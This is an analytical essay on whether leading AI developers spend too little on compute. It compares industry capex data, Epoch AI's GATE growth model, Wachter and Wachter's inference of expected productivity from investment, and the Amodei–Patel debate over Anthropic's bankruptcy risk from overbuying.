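# Do leading AI developers spend too little, given what control of the most advanced AI is worth?

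## What would count as spending too little, and how much is spent now

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Training and running these models takes compute, or computing capacity, which people measure in chips, gigawatts of electric power or dollars. Every developer has to decide well in advance how much compute to pay for.

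The people who run these companies say the stakes are very large. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI can earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He also warned that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn, 2026). He compares such AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners and expects computing clusters large enough to run it by about 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Yet Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to *The finances of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, it would spend about $40 billion a year, or about 4% of $1 trillion.

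Leading AI developers' spending looks small compared with what control of the most advanced AI is worth. Whether it is too small depends on whose gains count and on what more money would change.

### Who decides, and what the money buys

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their compute. Most of it belongs to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their spending on data centers and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex, because these assets last for years. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, so nearly all the risk comes from the decision to build.

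Much of what the money buys also wears out or becomes outdated quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years. The rest went on data centers, which last seven to 40 years.

Developers and hyperscalers want somewhat different things from this equipment. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, though its founders will largely keep control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", or use AI to build better AI, together with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defends a much bigger budget by saying that the cloud unit can grow by more than 40%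 in both 2027 and 2028 and could reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald, who counts uses of the word "superintelligence" in the companies' quarterly remarks, found none from Amazon or Google. A hyperscaler's capex is therefore better evidence of the cloud sales it expects than of what it would pay for world power.

Shareholders and lenders also influence how much developers spend. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in late October 2026, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slowing growth in search advertising explains part of that fall. Microsoft, which beat expectations, rose about 4%. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the financing of data centers, puts worldwide issuance of AI debt at $113 billion in June 2026 and $23 billion in September. Large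 deals make monthly figures volatile, but a data center executive also told the *Financial Times* that financing had become much harder. Governments can also subsidize construction, refuse permits or restrict the sale of chips.

### Three standards

Frontier control means having the most capable AI, the compute to run it, and enough of a lead to shape markets or the balance of power. A company whose model tops the rankings for six weeks does not have frontier control. The strategic value of a lead is the gain from being ahead of rivals, beyond the profit from selling AI. Claims that a lead would bring decisive power are claims about its strategic value.

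People who say that developers spend too little may be using any of three standards. The first is the private optimum, the spending that maximizes one firm's expected profit, given what its rivals do. The second is the social optimum, the spending that is best for everyone affected, including people whose harms or benefits don't appear in the firm's accounts. The third is the amount that would secure a lead over rivals, however large.

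A made-up case shows how much they can differ. Two developers, A and B, compete for a lead worth $400 billion to whichever gets it. B spends $100 billion. A's chance of getting the lead equals its share of the two firms' combined spending.

| A spends | A's chance of leading | A's expected winnings | Winnings minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 33% | $133 billion | $83 billion |
| $100 billion | 50% | $200 billion | $100 billion |
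| $200 billion | 67% | $267 billion | $67 billion |
| $400 billion | 80% | $320 billion | −$80 billion |

A's private optimum is to spend $100 billion. That is far too little to secure the lead, since it gives A only a 50% chance of winning, and an 80% chance would cost $400 billion, the whole value of the prize. For society, $100 billion may be too much. If the same AI arrives on the same date whichever firm wins, the $200 billion that A and B together spend only determines which of them collects the prize.

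Of the three verdicts, the social one changes most easily with the assumptions. If the spending instead brings forward medical discoveries, and most of the benefit goes to patients rather than to A or B, $100 billion could be too little. If haste also makes a disaster more likely, the same amount could again be too much. Someone can consistently think both that Anthropic should buy more compute for its shareholders' sake and that the world would be better off if nobody bought more.

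### The marginal rule

Spending reaches the private or social optimum when the last dollar adds one dollar of expected value. If V(x) is the expected value, in today's money, of spending x, then the net gain is V(x) − x, which peaks where V′(x) = 1, provided that returns diminish. In the case above, that point is exactly $100 billion. V includes the firm's own gains for the private optimum and everybody's gains for the social optimum. The lead-securing sum is set by a target instead of this rule, and reaching the target may cost more than it is worth.

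Under this rule, a larger prize justifies more spending only if that spending raises the firm's chance of winning it. If frontier control were worth $10 trillion to a firm, another $10 billion would pay for itself if it raised the firm's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. That gain is small enough to make the charge of underinvestment worth considering. But the additional $10 billion has to produce the gain, whatever the first $40 billion achieved. The chance may hardly change if a rival matches the purchase or the chips arrive after the race is over, and it falls if sales disappoint and the purchase bankrupts the firm.

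For equipment that lasts several years, economists put the rule in yearly terms. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) say that one more dollar of capital should earn each year what it costs to hold, which is the return investors require plus depreciation. Servers that last six years lose about 17% of their cost a year. If investors want 10%, a dollar's worth of servers has to bring in about 27 cents a year after running costs. Wachter and Wachter then work backwards from firms' investment to infer how much AI those firms must expect, which assumes that the firms already spend the right amount for themselves.

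### What the industry spends

The same paper has the most careful tally of spending, based mainly on company filings and forecasts. It covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five firms, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
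| Share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

This is a lot of money by the standards of earlier building booms. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5% of GDP. Parekh gives a lower figure for internet and telecom, 1.1%, and 2.2% for the railroads. The forecast for 2026 exceeds even the railroad figure.

These shares are rough, however. They divide the firms' worldwide spending by US output alone, so they overstate American investment. The totals also include warehouses and offices. Amazon's cloud unit, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. But the table omits xAI and the smaller specialist cloud companies, which added about $38 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figures firm by firm from contracts and leases, because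 no company had issued formal guidance for that year.

The table implies $690 billion of capex in 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but their guidance had risen to $720–740 billion by the end of October, by Fitzgerald's count. Adding the table's $65 billion for Oracle gives roughly $795 billion, or 2.5% of GDP. The companies have promised to spend more in 2027, in phrases such as "meaningfully more", but have given no figures. Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend a trillion dollars between them that year. Capex also excludes commitments to future purchases, of which Alphabet alone reported $924 billion at the end of September.

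TrendForce, a market research firm, tracks a wider group that adds four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, to the five American ones. It has raised its forecast for the group's 2026 capex. In May, its *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the total at $830 billion. By October, the forecast was $957 billion, more than double the 2025 total, and TrendForce expected over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Forecasts may now be starting to fall. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Wall Street analysts had begun to trim theirs by mid-November, although companies that rent out chips had customers lined up for years to come.

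Dollar figures also overstate the growth in equipment. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 and shipments by almost 36%, which implies that the average server will cost about 40% more. Newer systems are more powerful, which explains part of the increase, but shortages, above all of memory chips, explain an uncertain share of it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe, because 68% of the roughly $1.3 trillion in capex that TrendForce forecast in August is about $880 billion, nearly as much as the $920 billion it now projects for all AI servers, processors included. Large advance payments to memory makers might partly explain the high figure.

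### How much of it reaches the frontier

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Josh You estimates that frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10% to 15% of the total. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world total, but they use much of it to rank posts and advertisements or, in Google's case, to serve outside cloud customers. Weaker language models, freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and other fields take up much of the rest.

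Newer figures support the estimate, but they depend on how long new chips are assumed to wait before they are used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) measures compute in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its middle estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million units for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier division and 0.62 million for xAI, or about 6.1 million in all. If the delay is three months, about 16 million units were running worldwide, and the five developers had 38% of them. A six-month delay lowers the total to 12 million and raises their share to 51%. The shorter delay is more plausible because the cloud company CoreWeave had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025.

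Industry totals therefore overstate spending on frontier AI, perhaps by a factor of two or three. If 38% of the five firms' 2026 capex went to frontier developers, they would account for about $290 billion of the $755 billion total. This is only a rough estimate, because the 38% figure is for chips in use in 2025, while the capex pays for future chips and buildings. Developers also use only part of their compute to improve their models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers.

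Leading developers' share of the world's compute is probably rising. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration by You, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute. If theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Developers can at first expand by outbidding other users of chips, and You suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI caused much of a 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026. Once other users have little compute left to give up, developers can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling their compute every year, they would then need the world's AI capex, which may reach $1 trillion in 2027, to more than double annually.

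## Two economic models: the best level of spending and what actual spending implies

In one economic model, the best level of AI investment is far above even $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI released the model, GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), in March 2025 to simulate how AI investment and the world economy affect each other. On its standard settings, the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). That is more than a fifth of the world's annual output and about 65 times the $381 billion that the five big American technology companies spent on capex in 2025.

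Wachter and Wachter infer expectations from actual spending, and find that the expected jump in productivity is large but much smaller than Amodei's forecasts imply.

### How GATE turns money into growth

GATE treats the world as one economy. Investment buys compute, which lets AI do more kinds of work. This raises output, and part of that output pays for more compute. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) give the equations in *GATE*, the model's technical paper.

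Let H be the number of operations a year that one dollar's worth of hardware can perform, and Q the number that all the world's AI hardware can perform. If the world adds hardware worth i dollars a year, then

yearly change in Q = iH − 0.3Q

because 30% of the hardware fails or becomes obsolete each year. Better software makes each operation go further, so the model multiplies Q by a software factor, S, to get "effective compute": C = QS. At the start, H grows by 27.5% a year and S by 70%. Better chips add power only to new purchases, while better software improves every machine already running. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised this distinction as true to the industry. Research spending speeds up both kinds of progress, but with steeply diminishing returns: doubling the research budget raises the rate of progress by only about 10%.

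Buying quickly costs extra, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized machines and materials. If new hardware adds a fraction g to the existing stock in a year, the bill is

[(1 + 2g)^4 − 1] / 8

times what the whole existing stock would cost at ordinary prices. When the world adds 10% to its stock, it pays about a third more than the ordinary price. When it adds 100%, it pays ten times the ordinary price.

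GATE next uses the size of the largest training run so far, measured in effective operations, to estimate the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. It ranks the tasks by difficulty and assumes that AI can already do 10% of them. The share stays at 10% until AI's capability reaches about 10^30.6 operations, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase, reaching 100% at 10^36.5. The largest run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. Extra computing while a model is in use can substitute for up to about a 300-fold increase in training. Even so, training runs have to grow about 230-fold before automation resumes and about 200-million-fold before it is complete, though better software supplies part of that growth.

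Compute that isn't busy with training runs "digital workers", who do the automatable tasks alongside people. Output is

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is a constant, and T is the combined work of people and AI. T is not a simple sum, because an economy needs all its tasks. If Tᵢ is the amount of work that goes into task i, then

T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

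A negative ρ means that plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and everyone moves to the other half. T can then rise to at most 5.8 times its level when people did everything. Without new buildings or machines, output can rise to at most 3.1 times its earlier level. If AI does 90% of tasks, the limits are about 345 times for T and 45 times for output. Economists call this drag from the remaining human tasks a Baumol effect. The drag is strong at first but weakens quickly as AI comes close to doing every task.

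Finally, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, computing hardware, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner maximizes the discounted sum of people's well-being, where well-being from consumption c is

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), with η = 1.45

The discount rate is 5% a year, or slightly less after allowing for population growth. The formula also gives an extra dollar less weight when people are richer, so if consumption were ten times higher, an extra dollar would count for one twenty-eighth as much.

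### Why the best amount comes out at $25 trillion

Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, explain the figure by the size of the world's wage bill. Workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do their work, so reaching it even a little sooner is worth a great deal.

As a simplified example, suppose full automation is ten years away and would add $50 trillion a year to output. Bringing it forward by a year would gain the world $50 trillion a decade from now, which is worth about $30 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. Spending $25 trillion would therefore pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by ten months. GATE's planner values the gain at less than this, because people in an automated economy would be rich and an extra dollar would mean less to them. The planner still spends the money, years before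 AI produces much.

According to Potlogea and Ho, the world economy in the model can already grow by more than 20% a year when only 30% of tasks are automated.

The exact number is not very reliable. When Epoch AI announced the model in *GATE* (2025), the standard settings resulted in 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, going into AI development, which Epoch called unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho gave 24%. Under the same settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely and which astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI warns users that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts, that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns, and that the software sometimes fails to find the true optimum.

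Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the best level of spending would still be $2.5 trillion, more than six times what the five companies spent. The more serious doubts are about for whom that level would be best.

### How much of the gain a company can keep

GATE's planner counts every benefit to everybody, while a developer counts only what it can charge for. Competition among developers pushes the price of AI work toward the cost of running it, so much of the saving goes to customers. Rivals also copy useful ideas, suppliers of scarce chips and memory raise their prices, and governments tax what is left. The *GATE* paper does not model competing firms, prices, wages or interest rates, so it cannot show how the gain would be divided.

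GATE's cost formula gives a rough estimate of how small the industry's share of the gain would have to be to explain the difference. For very large purchases, the total cost rises with the fourth power of the amount of hardware. Suppose developers and their backers together keep a share s of the gain. If every extra machine is equally useful, their best level of spending is proportional to s^(4/3), and the drop from $25 trillion to $381 billion corresponds to a share of about 4%. If extra machines become less useful as their number grows, so that benefits rise only with the logarithm of the amount of hardware, the best level of spending is proportional to s, and the share is about 1.5%. The five companies therefore spent roughly what an industry would spend if it expected to keep a few percent of the gain. An industry that expected to keep 20% should have spent between $3 trillion and $5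 trillion.

So GATE supports the claim that developers spend less than is in their own financial interest only if they can keep a large amount of the value AI creates. Their leaders do seem to expect this when they speak of trillions in yearly revenue.

Epoch tested one version of this problem. An optional setting, the "R&D wedge", makes the planner underrate the effect of research on chips and software, as companies might if their discoveries also helped their rivals. When Potlogea and Ho set the wedge at 10, the model's AI investment in 2025 barely changed, which they take as a sign that uncaptured benefits are not the full explanation. But the wedge applies only to research. The planner still counts the whole gain from buying hardware and from automating work, and in the leaner case just described, most of that gain goes to others rather than the company. The test is therefore weak evidence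 about a developer that pays for a data center and then has to sell its services in a competitive market.

A company's gain can also be larger than society's, so a $50 trillion wage bill that a company may hope to take over is not in itself a measure of new wealth. Suppose an AI costs $40,000 a year to run, and its developer charges an employer $45,000 a year to replace a worker paid $50,000. The developer and the employer each gain $5,000. If the worker finds an equally productive job, society gains too, because more work gets done. If the worker stays idle, society uses $40,000 of computing a year to produce what the worker already produced. GATE's standard version rules out such losses because it assumes that every displaced worker moves to another task at once and at no cost.

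### What would shrink the figure

Of the changes Potlogea and Ho tried, doubt about how far automation can go had the largest effect on the best level of investment for 2025. They kept the R&D wedge and had the planner assign a 50% chance to AI never getting past 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it being able to do all of them. The best investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, or about $16 trillion, which is still about 40 times what the five companies spent.

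Several other assumptions are so uncertain that the model lets users choose from a wide range.

| Assumption in GATE | Standard setting | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective training compute that automates every task | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Exponent in the cost of rapid expansion | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Time over which compute can expand without steep extra cost | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
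| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Discount rate | 5% a year | 3% to 7% |

The estimate of the compute needed for full automation is the weakest of these. Erdil and colleagues took the standard value from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the computation done by human brains and evolution. At the low end of the range, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about 22% of tasks. At the high end, it automates only 11%, after a much longer wait. If the high end is right, spending a trillion dollars now does little to make the payoff come sooner.

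The extra cost of buying hardware quickly matters in a similar way. Doubling the world's stock of hardware within a year costs about four times the ordinary price if the exponent is 3 and 24 times if it is 5. If the extra cost is steep, the world does better to spread its purchases over several years. Some limits may remain however much is spent. The *GATE* paper mentions research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. The model ignores both these delays and shortages of training data.

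According to Epoch's announcement, the result is unrealistic partly because the model lets software take over any job once it is capable enough, even a job like bricklaying that also requires a robot to lift the bricks. Potlogea and Ho suggest other possible reasons why actual spending differs from the model's. Investors may expect governments to block the use of AI or tax its profits heavily. They may not know what automating physical work would cost. They may dislike bets whose odds they can't judge, assume the future will resemble the past, or copy each other. They may also see something that GATE gets wrong. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main cause, but the result should still move people somewhat toward thinking the world invests too little.

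Some of GATE's omissions suggest that the best level of spending is even higher than the model estimates. GATE holds technology outside AI constant, so AI in the model never discovers a better battery or a new drug. Some AI researchers also object that the model rules out very rapid self-improvement by AI software.

The most important omission for the social optimum is harm. GATE's planner maximizes the welfare of one representative household, so a loss to workers and an equal gain to shareholders cancel out. The model also leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI, which could matter even if they were unlikely. World output is about $110 trillion a year. If it continued at that level forever, it would be worth $2,200 trillion today, discounted at 5% a year. If the rush to invest added one percentage point to the chance of losing all of it, the expected cost would be $22 trillion,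 nearly as much as the investment. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that their conclusion has to be weighed against such harms, but the $25 trillion figure does not include them.

### What the companies must expect

GATE doesn't use the information in actual spending. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, extract it with a model that divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else.

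The AI sector produces

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where K is its capital and z its productivity. An extra dollar of capital earns (1/3)(z/K)^(2/3) a year, which falls as capital piles up. Wachter and Wachter assume a required real return of 15% and depreciation of 25% a year, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year to cover its cost. Their general formula for the best capital stock is

K* = z × [αΩ / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α))

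Here α is capital's share of output (one third), r is the required return and δ is depreciation. Ω allows for the chance that productivity will jump in the coming year. It equals 1 if nobody expects a jump, and the best capital stock is then 0.76z. Capital should rise in proportion to productivity, so anyone who wants 2.7 times as much capital must believe productivity is 2.7 times as high.

Calculating that number requires the capital stock before the boom and the spending since. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out, they owned $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion, counting forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027. If they had raised their stock to its new best level at once in 2024, and then only replaced what wore out, that total would fit a multiple of 2.69. Raising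 the stock from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion would cost about $1,200 billion in the first year, including ordinary replacement. Replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years would cost about $1,250 billion in total.

The companies' purchases are spread over several years and have risen every year, so less of the equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027 than if they had bought it all in 2024. Adding up the same purchases year by year, with the same depreciation, gives a stock of about $2,160 billion, or 3.5 times the starting level. Wachter and Wachter note that the true timing would raise their estimate. Their formula would give a lower estimate of 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matched 2026, or 2.2 if AI equipment and buildings together lost only 15% of their value a year.

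Cheaper financing cannot explain the spending by itself. If capital were 2.7 times as large with no rise in productivity, the last dollar invested would earn only about 21 cents a year, less than the 25 cents lost to depreciation. Investors would have to accept losing 4% a year.

The prospect of further jumps in productivity can explain some of the spending, though. If companies see a 50% chance of another jump of the same size next year, Ω rises to 1.47 and the best capital stock is 78% larger, before any jump has happened. A 1.9-fold rise in productivity, with a 50% chance of another the same size next year, would justify as much capital as a 2.7-fold rise with no chance of more. Wachter and Wachter set the chance of further jumps close to zero until 2028 to keep the calculation simple, and they accept that this is unrealistic. Spending alone cannot show how much of the boom companies think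 has already happened and how much they think may still come.

### What that would do to the economy

A sector that is 2.7 times as productive produces 2.7 times as much once its capital has caught up. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI sector made up 3.1% of the economy before the boom, so the extra output adds about 5% to GDP. That is already far more than the 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates from the tasks AI can do.

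Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps, in 2029 and 2030, each as large as the first and each with a 50% probability.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | $3,192 billion |

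Only the moderate scenario is inferred from what the companies have spent. The other two depend on the 50% probabilities, which Wachter and Wachter chose because they express the greatest possible uncertainty. They cite the wide spread of published forecasts in support. The range of 5 to 58 percentage points is therefore based on both actual investment and an assumption about the future.

The last column shows that if no further jump comes, the sector needs only $441 billion a year to maintain its equipment, about 40% of the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027. Keeping investment near the 2027 level requires another jump as big as the one the companies are thought to have seen already.

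For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use stock prices to measure expectations about AI. Share prices in May 2026 were about 94 times yearly dividends. If investors require a return of 8%, those prices imply dividend growth of about 7% a year, which jumps of this size would produce if each year had a 4% chance of one. This step is less reliable than the rest because the prices cover the whole stock market, not just AI. Dividends also leave out the cash that many companies return by buying back shares, so investors may expect growth below 7%.

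### If the companies are wrong

Wachter and Wachter measure the rise in productivity that managers seem to believe in, and the managers may be mistaken.

In the model, a capital stock of $1,670 billion has to bring in about $670 billion a year after running costs, compared with $250 billion for the old stock. If productivity had not risen at all, Wachter and Wachter write, the buildout would be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". The larger stock would earn only about $345 billion a year, less than its depreciation of about $420 billion, so the companies would lose money even before paying interest. Share prices would fall, borrowers would miss payments, and some might go bankrupt. The cut in investment that followed would also reduce GDP growth.

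Competition could lead the companies to invest too much even if AI is as good as they think. When several firms race for the same customers, each may build for a market share that they can't all have. Total investment then exceeds what any one consistent forecast would justify. To see how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor.

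| Company | Capex in 2022, $ billion | Capex 2024–2027, $ billion | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 times |

Even the lowest figure is a doubling, but this only partly answers the objection. A company that expects to take customers from its rivals will also invest more, and in the model this looks the same as expecting better AI. Oracle's sixfold figure probably reflects its small starting point and a few very large contracts more than any special insight into the technology.

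Spending could just as easily understate what companies expect from AI. Managers may avoid risk and difficult decisions, or stick to familiar budgets. Firms with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. The model cannot show whether companies invest too little, because it assumes that they invest the right amount.

### Why both models can be right

GATE calculates how much spending would be best for the world if its assumptions about AI were true. Wachter and Wachter calculate what companies must believe if their current spending is best for them. It could be best for the world to spend $25 trillion and still make sense for companies to spend $381 billion, if the companies keep little of the gain or doubt that full automation is near.

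Much of the difference between the two models' results comes from beliefs about how productive AI will become. Wachter and Wachter translate Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year. Their total output would be $52 trillion a year, which is very close to the wage bill behind GATE's result and 22 times what Wachter and Wachter expect the AI sector to produce after 2027. Reaching that output would take about three further jumps, one more than in their singularity scenario. Under their formula, companies certain of such productivity should want 22 times the capital that the first jump justifies, or about $37 trillion. So a model based on private profit also gives a figure in the tens of trillions of dollars if companies share Amodei's beliefs.

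The models also differ in what spending does. In GATE, investment causes progress. A larger training run automates more tasks, so spending more brings the payoff sooner. In Wachter and Wachter's model, jumps in productivity arrive by chance, and companies can only prepare for them, which is worth much less than causing them. In the simplest version of their model, companies can also buy any amount of equipment at short notice, so only next year's prospects affect what they buy now. A company could be sure of a vast market in 2030 and still have no reason to stock up in 2026 on chips that lose a quarter of their value every year. Companies can't wait like this in GATE, where investing quickly is much more expensive, or in reality, where construction takes time. How early a developer should buy depends on which model is closer to the truth.

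Uncertainty narrows the gap further. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that Amodei's 22-fold expansion will arrive within a year and otherwise expects no change. Under Wachter and Wachter's formula, the company should hold about 2.2 times the capital that today's productivity justifies.

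## The Amodei and Patel dispute: why not buy more compute?

In the interview *We are near the end of the exponential* on February 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy far more compute. Amodei defended the company's spending by arguing that it could go bankrupt if the market it was waiting for arrived a year late. Neither GATE nor Wachter and Wachter's formula includes that risk.

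Amodei had just put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He also had a hunch, which he put at more like 50/50, that it would take only one to three years. Patel replied that the market for an AI that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner does would be worth trillions of dollars. He argued that anyone who expected it so soon should want the biggest data center they could get, and that caution made sense only for someone who expected slower progress. Other companies were spending more. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion, while Anthropic had announced $50 billion for American data centers.

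### Why revenue could lag behind the technology

Anthropic has to reserve data centers a year or two before it can use them, so in early 2026 Amodei was choosing its capacity for 2027. The company's annualized revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. To be ready for that, Anthropic would have to sign for $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over the five-year contracts Amodei assumed.

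Amodei is more confident in the technology than in how soon it will produce revenue. Once AI systems match human geniuses, he thinks, trillions of dollars in revenue could follow within a year or two, or conceivably five. His main example of the delay is medicine. An AI might invent a cure, but somebody still has to manufacture the drug and get it past regulators. COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public, and polio survives in a few places decades after the first vaccine. Businesses move faster than that, but not instantly. A company with 3,000 programmers adopts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, months later than start-ups do, because its lawyers, security staff and several layers of managers have to agree first.

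Patel had already dismissed slow adoption as an excuse. He pointed out that employers hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI could read a firm's files in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had worked well. If AI matched human workers, firms should adopt it faster than they hire people.

The example of Claude Code can't settle this disagreement, because it is much less capable than the AI the two men were discussing. Patel is probably right that better AI would shorten the lag, but some lag would remain because factories, clinical trials and regulators would slow down even a perfect worker. Amodei guesses that powerful AI would let revenue grow three- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a company with $10 billion in revenue would have between $90 billion and $1 trillion after two years.

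### How big a mistake would bankrupt Anthropic

Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. He said it would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

The $800 billion example is much weaker than the other two. Revenue that grows tenfold a year rises from $800 billion to $1 trillion in only about five weeks. In the example, Anthropic also spends all its expected revenue on compute. Later in the interview, Amodei describes a typical developer whose compute costs two-thirds of its revenue. Such a company would buy $667 billion of compute to serve $1 trillion of demand, and could still pay for it if revenue were only $800 billion.

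The table below shows how much outside money a company would need before its revenue caught up with its compute bill, assuming steady growth and ignoring salaries and other costs.

| What happens | Annualized revenue when the contract starts | Money needed if compute costs $1 trillion a year | Money needed if compute costs $667 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue is 20% short but keeps growing tenfold a year | $800 billion | $10 billion | None |
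| Revenue grows fivefold a year throughout | $250 billion | $400 billion | $150 billion |
| Tenfold growth continues, but a year late | $100 billion | $610 billion | $300 billion |
| Revenue grows fivefold a year, then only doubles each year | $250 billion | $920 billion | $340 billion |

Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026 and Anthropic raised $30 billion. Even with the smaller compute bill, fivefold growth would leave a gap five times as large as Anthropic's funding round. So Amodei's argument holds for a one-year delay, but not for a 20% shortfall. A lender would also have to decide whether to lend while the company was losing money at a rate of more than $400 billion a year, without knowing whether growth would continue. If revenue stayed at $800 billion a year, a contract costing $1 trillion a year would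 lose $200 billion every year until it ended.

In March 2026, Patel explained that he had meant that Amodei's statements were inconsistent, not that Amodei should gamble. In his view, someone who expects trillions of dollars within five years should not boast of buying compute cautiously. Amodei finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't reach trillions of dollars before 2030, and a five-year contract that began at the end of 2027 would run until the end of 2032, so the compute might well be worth its price over the whole contract. But Anthropic would have to survive the first year or two, and Amodei's position is consistent if nobody would lend the company enough to do so.

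### Whether the industry's total answers the question

Amodei also argued that the industry was already building as much as Patel's reasoning required. He estimated that it would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that the amount built would roughly triple each year, reaching around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, the capacity built in 2029 alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

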